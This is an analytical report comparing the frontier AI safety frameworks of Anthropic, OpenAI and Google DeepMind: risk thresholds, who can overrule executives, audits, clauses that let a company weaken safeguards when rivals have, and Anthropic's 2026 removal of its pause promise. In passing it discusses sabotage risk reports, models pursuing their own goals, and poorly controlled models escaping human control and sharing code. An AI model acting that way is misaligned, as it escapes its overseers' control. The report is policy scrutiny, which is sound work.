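Anthropic scored 100% for the frequency of its tests because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in computing power between tests. It dropped that schedule two months after SaferAI published the study. It also scored well for promising to share its test results with the public, its staff, its board and the government.

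Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described the ASL-2 measures at length, with security controls in six categories, including office access and suppliers. For ASL-3, it mostly described the results that safeguards had to achieve, so its most concrete list of measures applied to its less dangerous models. SaferAI scored both Anthropic and OpenAI at 40% for security measures and 40% for safeguards against misuse.

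Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. An auditor could easily check that Amazon uses one of these, AES-256, but that standard is in everyday commercial use, and naming it doesn't make Amazon's rule more demanding than a rival's promise to keep out state-backed hackers.

No framework scored above 10% for putting a figure on how well safeguards against misuse must work, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. None combines a level of harm with a probability to give a risk tolerance. OpenAI scored 16% for setting a risk tolerance, with partial credit for defining severe harm numerically, but it didn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score but scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance, which made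 it among the vaguest on the question IAPS had pressed in 2024.

The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite, after the assessment had closed. Given that rewrite and a gap of one point, the scores don't show which company would lead today.

### How Google DeepMind's framework became less precise

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 while SaferAI was working, so the researchers could score the change. They lowered Google DeepMind's marks on several criteria, mainly because the new text had fewer numbers and named fewer people.

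| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with major cyberattacks | Cuts the cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | Adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
| Faster AI research | Progress accelerates substantially ("e.g. 2x") from 2020–2024 rates | Progress accelerates substantially from "historical rates" |
| Help with CBRN weapons | Significantly assists a poorly resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols" | Helps in "reference scenarios" |
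| Safety case after release | "Will be updated" through new attacks and threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Evidence to watch after release | Misuse incidents, further tests, monitoring statistics, new threat models | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Who reviews the response to a warning | Bodies such as three named councils | No named body |

The cyberattack threshold shows the effect of the change. Suppose an attack on a power grid would cost a criminal group $1 million with the AI tools of 2024 and $100,000 with a new model. The new model would meet the threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) because it cut the cost tenfold. Security experts could dispute the two cost estimates, but they would know what to estimate. Under version 3.0, they would also need to estimate how many more groups would attempt such attacks, how many attacks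 would succeed and how much damage they would cause.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, presented the new definitions as sharper in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). This makes sense if "sharper" means closer to the harm that people want to prevent. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had conceded that "it is not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm". A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack might cause a disaster, or it might do little harm if defenders used the same technology. The new definitions address that problem, but outsiders no longer have a practical way to check them.

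Google DeepMind also changed its threshold for AI research in a way that SaferAI's list of changes doesn't mention. Version 2.0 applied the threshold to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress, while *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) applies it only to one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used for this, would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The company's early-warning tests might still flag such a model.

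In other ways, version 3.0 was stricter than version 2.0. Version 2.0 required approval of a safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release without significant restrictions. Version 3.0 required it before any external deployment, and before large-scale use inside Google for models that had reached a threshold on AI research. It also added a threshold for models that manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. SaferAI looked for four kinds of risk and noted that only Google DeepMind's framework covered them all. The framework became less specific but covered more models and dangers, and a single score can't show both changes.

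SaferAI somewhat overstated the loss of named bodies. Version 2.0 named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would approve Google DeepMind's plan once a model set off an early warning. It already left the decision to release a model to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body". Even so, before September 2025 a journalist or employee could have asked the AGI Safety Council whether it had carried out its periodic review of the framework, and afterwards there was no named body to ask.

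Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) restores little of this. It mentions information about incidents as a reason to revise a safety case, but still omits the cost figure, the "2x" and the names of the councils.

### Who can overrule whom

The three companies' rules on who makes the final decision differ more than you would expect from their overall scores. The table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is the version SaferAI scored, and the current versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

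| | Anthropic (2.2) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal teams and some outside experts, with no standing committee | Safety Advisory Group | Experts "as needed" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What the board does | Receives reports, approves changes to the policy | Oversees decisions through a committee and may reverse them | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
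| Other oversight | Long-Term Benefit Trust receives reports | None | None named |

Suppose each company's evaluators conclude that a new model has crossed a threshold, but the chief executive wants to release it without stronger safeguards.

At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject their advice or decide without consulting them. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can then demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

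At Anthropic, the chief executive would apparently have needed the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. If both agreed to release a model, they would have sent their decision and the supporting report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. SaferAI found no clause giving either body the power to stop it. Anthropic's directors could presumably overrule their chief executive, as most boards can, but the policy included no specific step for doing so.

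Outsiders can't tell whom Google DeepMind's chief executive would have to persuade. In a new governance section in version 3.1, the company calls its structure "well-established and comprehensive" and its responsibilities "clearly defined", but the section doesn't name anyone who holds them. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for still not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

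SaferAI's scores for individual criteria reflect these differences.

| What the framework provides for | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standing advisory committee | 10% | 90% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% |
| Executive responsible for risk | 75% | 0% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% |
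| Channels for staff to report violations | 90% | 25% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 90% | 10% |

Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI on governance overall. Much of its lead came from reporting and sharing information, which can make a bad decision more embarrassing but don't prevent it. OpenAI scored far higher on advisory committees, challenges to management and board oversight, which most directly affect whether anyone can resist a determined chief executive.

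The Responsible Scaling Officer is the main exception, since this second executive could stop a release by refusing to approve it. But SaferAI couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or to check them. Banks and other high-risk businesses usually separate these jobs, because someone who has approved a decision has a reason to defend it later. Anthropic's officer shared responsibility for the decision and also oversaw compliance with the policy.

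SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its advisory committee because the committee exists and the framework describes it well. The score doesn't reflect how easily the chief executive can ignore the committee.

The board's power to reverse decisions is worth more, at least on paper, but it is hard to know whether directors would use it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors who remember that might hesitate to block an important release. But reversing one decision is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and it would look less like a revolt because the board has written authority to do it.

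### A final decision in a doubtful case

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how much can depend on a company's leaders. Version 2.2 of the policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

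Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. But it wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Although Anthropic had defined this threshold more concretely than many others in the field, its leaders still had to use their judgment to decide whether the model was below it.

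Anthropic didn't rely on that judgment alone. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to settle whether the model had crossed it. "Clearly more capable than Opus 4.5" is a cruder test than the policy's, but it is much easier to apply.

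### What has changed in Anthropic's governance since version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". The clearest changes concern the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

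These powers matter because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick friendly ones. The trust used to receive reports that Anthropic wrote about itself, and it can now ask for a second opinion. But having a say in who reviews a report is still a weaker power than deciding whether the company releases a model.

OpenAI's arrangements have changed less. The April 2025 text still defines the roles of the advisory group, the chief executive and the board, at least until OpenAI finishes its rewrite.

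### Audits of compliance

An audit can cover whether a company followed its procedures or whether those procedures kept the risk low. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a safeguards report before a release without having to check whether the safeguards worked. This kind of review would have caught the evaluation that Anthropic finished three days late, but might have missed a filter that any competent attacker could get around.

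OpenAI's commitments are almost the reverse. It requires outsiders to validate its security controls and provides for outside testers to attack its safeguards, both matters of substance. But it doesn't commit to letting anyone audit whether it follows the framework as a whole, so no outside reviewer would be responsible for noticing if its leaders skipped a required report.

Google DeepMind promises neither kind. It reviews its framework and assesses its own adherence at least once a year, but it doesn't commit to publishing the result of that assessment. SaferAI gave it 10% for external audit. G42 got the highest score, 90%, for promising yearly external audits of compliance.

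Anthropic's external reviews of Risk Reports, which began with version 3, go further than its old compliance reviews because reviewers must address the substance of its safety claims. For models that reach its threshold on automated research, Anthropic plans a review by at least one outside party that is both expert and "disinterested".

Reviewers also need to be free to publish what they find. SaferAI scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Without that commitment, a company could allow an outside evaluation and then ask the evaluators to soften or withhold the result.

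Employees are also likely to notice a violation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let them report one anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned the officer. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation, and not to use contracts that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, it published a revised procedure with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI mentions a whistleblower policy in its framework, but SaferAI found no promise there to protect people who use it.

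An employee can easily report a late test or a missing required document, but can't as easily report that the company's leaders wrongly considered a risk acceptable, because the leaders are entitled to make that judgment.

### Whether any clause demands anything

SaferAI treated "we will" as stronger than "we may", but Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued that even "we will" guarantees nothing. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined OpenAI's current framework using affordance theory, which psychologists and designers use to study what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for people to do.

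The theory sorts these effects by strength. An object "requests" an action if people can get around it and "demands" the action if they can't. It can also "encourage", "discourage" or "allow" an action, or "refuse" it entirely. A speed limit sign requests that drivers slow down, because they can ignore it, while a locked gate refuses them entry. The researchers applied these terms to the clauses that govern OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board.

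They concluded that OpenAI's framework demands nothing. It requests tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, but the chief executive controls their resources and can bypass them. It also requests board oversight but doesn't guarantee it. They put only one clause, on "filibustering", in either of the two strongest classes. It refuses the advisory group any power to block the chief executive.

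Some of their other findings are weaker. They criticized OpenAI's framework for prioritizing only 3 of the 24 risk categories in a database compiled at MIT. But the other 21 include unfair discrimination, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which a policy on sudden, large-scale catastrophes was never meant to cover. They also wrote that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" abilities to cause severe harm, because it removed that category from its framework. Such models no longer get a label, but this doesn't give anyone a new reason to release them, so "allows" would be more accurate than "encourages".

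They also argued that the board's oversight isn't independent, because Altman helps lead the Safety and Security Committee. Their evidence was OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which named Altman among its four leaders. But by the time they wrote, Altman had left the committee, which OpenAI had reorganized in September 2024 with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair.

Their central argument, which doesn't depend on these points, is that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and the company's leaders can set it aside. They acknowledged that they had analyzed only OpenAI's document, but the argument applies equally to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That promise was much firmer than anything in OpenAI's text on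 ordinary releases, but Anthropic could still amend it. The current version supports the argument more directly, since Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework" and describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments".

The argument about the chief executive applies less fully to Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders had no standing advisory group to overrule, so on that point its policy gave them at least as much freedom as OpenAI's does. But Anthropic's policy required two people to agree, where OpenAI's requires one, and reports had to reach the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse a decision. In Coggins and colleagues' terms, all of these arrangements would count as requests.

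Anthropic's policy would also do a little better on models below the thresholds. Every framework with a threshold lets a company release models just below it with lighter protections. Version 2.2 specified those protections in its detailed ASL-2 standard, while OpenAI's framework has no equivalent list for models rated below High.

The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish between voluntary policies. If nothing in a voluntary policy can be a requirement, a precise promise falls into the same class as an empty one. Yet voluntary promises can change what a company does, as Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases did with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have broken its word by releasing that model without the stronger safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind could leave a safety case unchanged for a year after a release without breaking its own, because it wrote only that it "may" update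 the case.

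## Clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a rival has them

A framework can also contain exceptions that let a company depart from a firm promise without breaking it. The most far-reaching ones let a company lower its safeguards when a rival has a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had such an exception in a footnote from October 2024 to February 2026. GovAI called this exception an "escape clause". OpenAI has had a whole section on the subject since April 2025.

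*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, traced these clauses through successive frameworks. It found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means a model would stop being critical once a rival had an equally dangerous one.

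### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk in some baseline situation without it. Companies often prefer to measure marginal risk because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that without AI, the chance of a biological disaster would be 1% a year, and that a careless company releases a model that raises it to 1.5%. A second company is considering releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. Its model alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk in a world without AI, but it might add only 0.1 points once the rival's model is available, because most of the attackers it could help can already get help from that model. The absolute risk would then be 1.6%.

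IAPS had objected to a threshold that changed with the risk from sources other than AI. A competitor's model is an even less stable baseline, because a single release can change it overnight.

Other industries rarely let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. European transport regulators require new systems to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Williams and colleagues doubted that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. They did find similar reasoning in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already have it. But those laboratories, unlike AI companies, are strictly regulated.

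### How the three companies introduced their clauses

Anthropic's original policy had only the narrow emergency exception that IAPS had noted, for cases such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception applied only if AI could help prevent the disaster, and Anthropic had to consult governments.

In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception considerably. It now applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic might then lower its required safeguards because the extra risk from its models would be small. Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, and the exception no longer required an emergency in which AI could help.

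The same version opened with Anthropic's commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", a promise about absolute risk. The footnote replaced that with a test of marginal risk whenever a rival's safeguards were weak enough. GovAI concluded that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were firm.

Neither OpenAI's 2023 framework nor Google DeepMind's first framework had such a clause. OpenAI added one in version 2. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, which lets it adjust its recommended security level for model weights if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also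 wrote that some of its other protections would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar ones. This reads as an explanation in advance for not adopting those protections, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify when it would not adopt them.

### The conditions compared

The table compares the wording in force in late 2025, when all three companies had a clause of this kind.

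| | Anthropic (2.2) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival must have done | Passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Made a similar model publicly available with weaker security |
| Standard of proof | None stated | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | None stated |
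| Must the company announce the change? | It must acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own | Yes, publicly | No |
| Must it stay more protective than the rival? | No | Yes, and share information to validate this | No |
| Must it find that total risk would not rise? | No, the clause assumes a "small" increase | Yes, no meaningful increase | No |
| Must it seek regulation? | Yes, from the US government | No | No |

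OpenAI's exception had stricter conditions than Anthropic's on almost every point. Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, while OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already built the system. OpenAI also has to assess the effect on total risk in each case. Anthropic's clause stated as a general fact that the company's own contribution to risk would be small, and did not explicitly require the company to check.

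The duty to stay more protective matters because it stops a company from dropping below its rival's safeguards. Without it, two companies could keep lowering their safeguards below each other's indefinitely. The duty prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but Anthropic's footnote did not include one.

But the floor may be very low. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of 100 test attacks and a rival's stop 40. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 41 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet that requirement. The condition on total risk would then be the only meaningful limit, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

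Anthropic's clause was more demanding on regulation because the company promised to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to bring the risk down to acceptable levels. Unlike OpenAI's conditions, this promise addressed the cause of the problem. But it would have been hard to enforce, because Anthropic didn't specify how much lobbying would count as significant, and it already lobbied on AI safety.

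These clauses are the clearest case in which the company with the more detailed policy had the looser rule. Anthropic's clause was a few lines in a footnote and was less exact than OpenAI's, yet it could have lowered the safeguards that its policy described over many pages.

### Three things a company would have to show

To justify weaker safeguards on these grounds, a company must show that the rival's model is over the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues argued that all three are very hard to verify, and noted that none of the frameworks explains how the company would verify them.

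Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic couldn't determine whether Claude Opus 4 had passed its weapons threshold, although it could test the model without safeguards. It would know far less about a rival's model. Someone testing the public product may not be able to tell whether the model is refusing to answer a dangerous question or doesn't have the ability. Published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, or come from tests that aren't comparable. Companies can reduce the problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but a careless rival has little reason to agree.

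Under these clauses, uncertainty can also wrongly favor weaker safeguards. When Anthropic was unsure about its own model, Opus 4, it assumed the worst and strengthened its safeguards. But a company that assumes the worst about a rival's model gains a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

The rival's safeguards are just as hard to assess, since companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. For example, a rival's model might answer a dangerous question, but the company's staff might notice and ban the account the next day. A competitor who tested the model for an afternoon would record a failure and never learn about the ban. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues added that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably.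 Commercial pressure could also bias the comparison, because a company saves money if it finds that its rival is careless.

Even with perfect information about its rival, the company would have to predict how weakening its safeguards would affect total risk. For misuse, the argument for weakening them assumes that anyone the safeguards now stop would use the rival's model instead. According to the brief, this holds only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

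All three conditions are doubtful. A terrorist might try the best-known chatbot and never hear of an obscure one with weaker filters. Switching between two commercial chatbots is usually easy, but running a large downloadable model takes some skill and hardware. And two models may be more useful than one if the first is better at planning and the second at laboratory problems.

The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control, because each one adds to the total risk. If two poorly controlled models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. With five such models, it is 4.9%. Williams and colleagues also worried that escaped models could make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

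Some of their other examples are less relevant to these frameworks, which address catastrophes. They pointed out that bad health advice and harm to users' mental health grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model. But a company could lower its safeguards against bioweapons without changing how its model talks about medicine.

### How small increases add up

A company might do all of this honestly and correctly and still contribute to a large increase in risk, because its competitors can make the same calculation.

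Suppose five companies' models together create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and each company considers a rise of one tenth too small to be meaningful. One company weakens its safeguards, and the total rises to 1.1%. The next takes that as its baseline and does the same, bringing the total to 1.21%. Once all five have done so, the risk is 1.61%. If each does it a second time, the risk reaches 2.59%, more than double the original, although no company took a step it considered meaningful.

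A fixed baseline would prevent this. If every company had to compare the new total with the original 1%, the second company would have to stop, because its decision would put the risk 21% above the starting point. OpenAI's clause forbids a meaningful increase but doesn't specify the date or level from which to measure it. Anthropic's clause referred only to the increase attributable to Anthropic, which each of the five companies in the example could truthfully have called small.

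Williams and colleagues called this gradual process a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also described a faster one, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly do the same to avoid losing business. In both cases, companies lower their safeguards to match those of the least responsible company.

### The companies' defence

The companies reply that a lone company's safeguards may achieve very little. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and delays a model by six months, while a rival already offers an equally capable model without it. If attackers use the rival's model instead, the safeguard adds almost no safety. OpenAI makes this point, writing that a careless rival would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Williams and colleagues accepted that the reasoning is intuitively sensible.

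The argument for these clauses is most convincing when the rival has published its model's weights. Outsiders can then remove the model's refusals and test it thoroughly, so they have much less to guess about. Spending heavily to prevent the theft of a similar model also makes little sense if thieves can download one for free. Google DeepMind's September 2025 provision covers a situation fairly close to this one, which makes its scope the most defensible of the three, even though the provision has the fewest conditions.

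Anthropic later argued more broadly, in version 3, that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies "would set the pace". The careful ones, it said, would fall behind and could no longer do useful safety research or steer the technology toward the public good. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because no company wants to be careful alone, even if every company would prefer that all of them were.

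The defence rests on the assumption that rivals' behavior is fixed, which Anthropic's chief executive disputes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that responsible practices spread between companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He wrote that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some practice, those companies become much more interested in it. If he is right, a company that lowers its safeguards does more harm than its own marginal risk suggests, because it also stops putting pressure on its rivals to improve. Amodei acknowledged that competition can also drive companies to weaken their practices, which is the only effect the frameworks' clauses account for.

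Courts may not accept the defence either. Williams and colleagues compared the companies to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines was enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, yet in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. A company that recognized a danger and then removed its protection against it would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

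### Anthropic's commitments about competitors since version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and replaced the footnote with Appendix A, which sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
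|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
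| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | A "significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

GovAI explained that the new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker commitments for future models and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

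The reversal also changes the default when too little is known about competitors, which Anthropic expects to happen often. Previously, the strong safeguards stayed in place in that situation. Under Appendix A, the stricter commitments apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence, so a lack of information leaves it with the weaker ones. Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models, and three publish excellent safety arguments while the fourth publishes nothing. Appendix A doesn't require any delay, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful.

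In two respects, though, version 3 is stricter than the policy it replaced. First, Anthropic now promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against basic chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Under the old footnote, it could have lowered those too. Second, if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must explain in its Risk Report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

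OpenAI's clause has no such approval step. But Anthropic doesn't have to stay more protective than its rivals or find that total risk won't rise. It also decides for itself whether a comparison played a major or minor role.

Anthropic has changed Appendix A only slightly since then. In version 3.1, it added that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. OpenAI's clause has not changed since April 2025, unless the rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 alters it. Google DeepMind's main changes in version 3.1 of its framework were lower capability levels and stronger security.

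### Whether any company has used these clauses

The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead may already be relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, but the filing didn't identify those models or give dates. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a highly capable model is "imminent", which is a requirement in Appendix A.

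They would also need to know how far behind the competition is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) predicted that Anthropic would end up with a lead of less than a month. If that is right, the commitment could delay a model by a few weeks at most, because it lapses once Anthropic loses its lead.

That month, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But Amodei described the steps Anthropic had taken to slow down and submit to outside checks as "voluntary and unilateral", which suggests that it wasn't applying a commitment that depends on its competitors.

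No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) defends its assessment of misalignment, the danger of models pursuing goals of their own, with eight main claims. As worded, these claims concern the company's own models, safeguards and analysis, and none depends on how its rivals behave.

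OpenAI's silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used its clause, because it would have to announce the change. Google DeepMind's silence is weaker evidence, because its framework lets it adjust a security level without telling anyone. Anthropic's old footnote required the company to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, but didn't explicitly require it to announce that it had lowered a safeguard.

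## The promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

A company needs a competitor clause only if it has promised to hold something back. In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had some rule for halting work on a dangerous model. Anthropic's rule was the most explicit, but the company removed it on 24 February 2026.

### How each company would have stopped in late 2025

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as those safeguards, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If it couldn't keep the weights secure, it would delete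 them. It would also monitor the models it was still training, and pause work on any that became as capable as the one it couldn't secure.

This rule was demanding because deleting the weights would waste what Anthropic had spent training the model. But the same two executives decided whether interim measures were good enough, and Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely. Anthropic could have to stop training if its security was inadequate, but inadequate filters against misuse could only stop a release.

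OpenAI's rule applies later. A High rating requires safeguards before release but doesn't stop development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Its leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

Google DeepMind did not describe a sequence of steps. It gave examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, and readers had to infer that it would hold a model back in other cases.

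| | Anthropic (2.2) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applied | A model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready | A model reached Critical before OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level | Safeguards hadn't brought a risk down to an "acceptable level" |
| What had to stop | Use of the model, storage of its weights, or training of equally capable models | Further development | Deployment, until a governance body approved the safety case |
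| Who decided | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone the chief executive chose | "The appropriate governance function" |

On paper, Anthropic's rule was the most specific of the three and the strictest, because it could require the company to stop training at roughly the level of danger at which OpenAI would continue. But Anthropic had written these steps for ASL-3, and it had been applying ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025. By the end of that year, the specific part of the rule mostly covered a danger the company already had protections against.

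The promise to pause was least precise at ASL-4, the level where Anthropic was most likely to need to pause next. For that level, it had only the general promise at the start of its policy and a set of standards that, as GovAI noted, Anthropic had never clearly defined.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It moved several of the old promises into the industry recommendations and dropped others.

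| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without adequate safeguards | Public commitment not to train or deploy | Removed |
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Interim measures, withdrawal, deletion, paused training | Removed |
| Theft of weights by states | ASL-4 Security Standard | RAND's fourth security level, as a recommendation to the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Threshold that required a written case on the risks | Removed |
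| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Threshold with stronger safeguards to follow | Threshold kept, with a "strong argument" for safety recommended to the industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered together with chemical and biological weapons | Removed |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, with no threshold | Removed |
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 protections, as a duty |

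That same month, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to write a case on misalignment risks. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic no longer commits to writing one, although some of the same analysis may appear in its Risk Reports.

Anthropic didn't explain in the policy why it had dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. GovAI guessed that the company now thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, OpenAI saw cyber risks differently, because about six months later it rated a model Critical in cybersecurity.

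The recommendations are also vaguer than the standards they replaced. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model won't cause catastrophic harm, and Anthropic concedes that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, but until they do, each company will judge its own.

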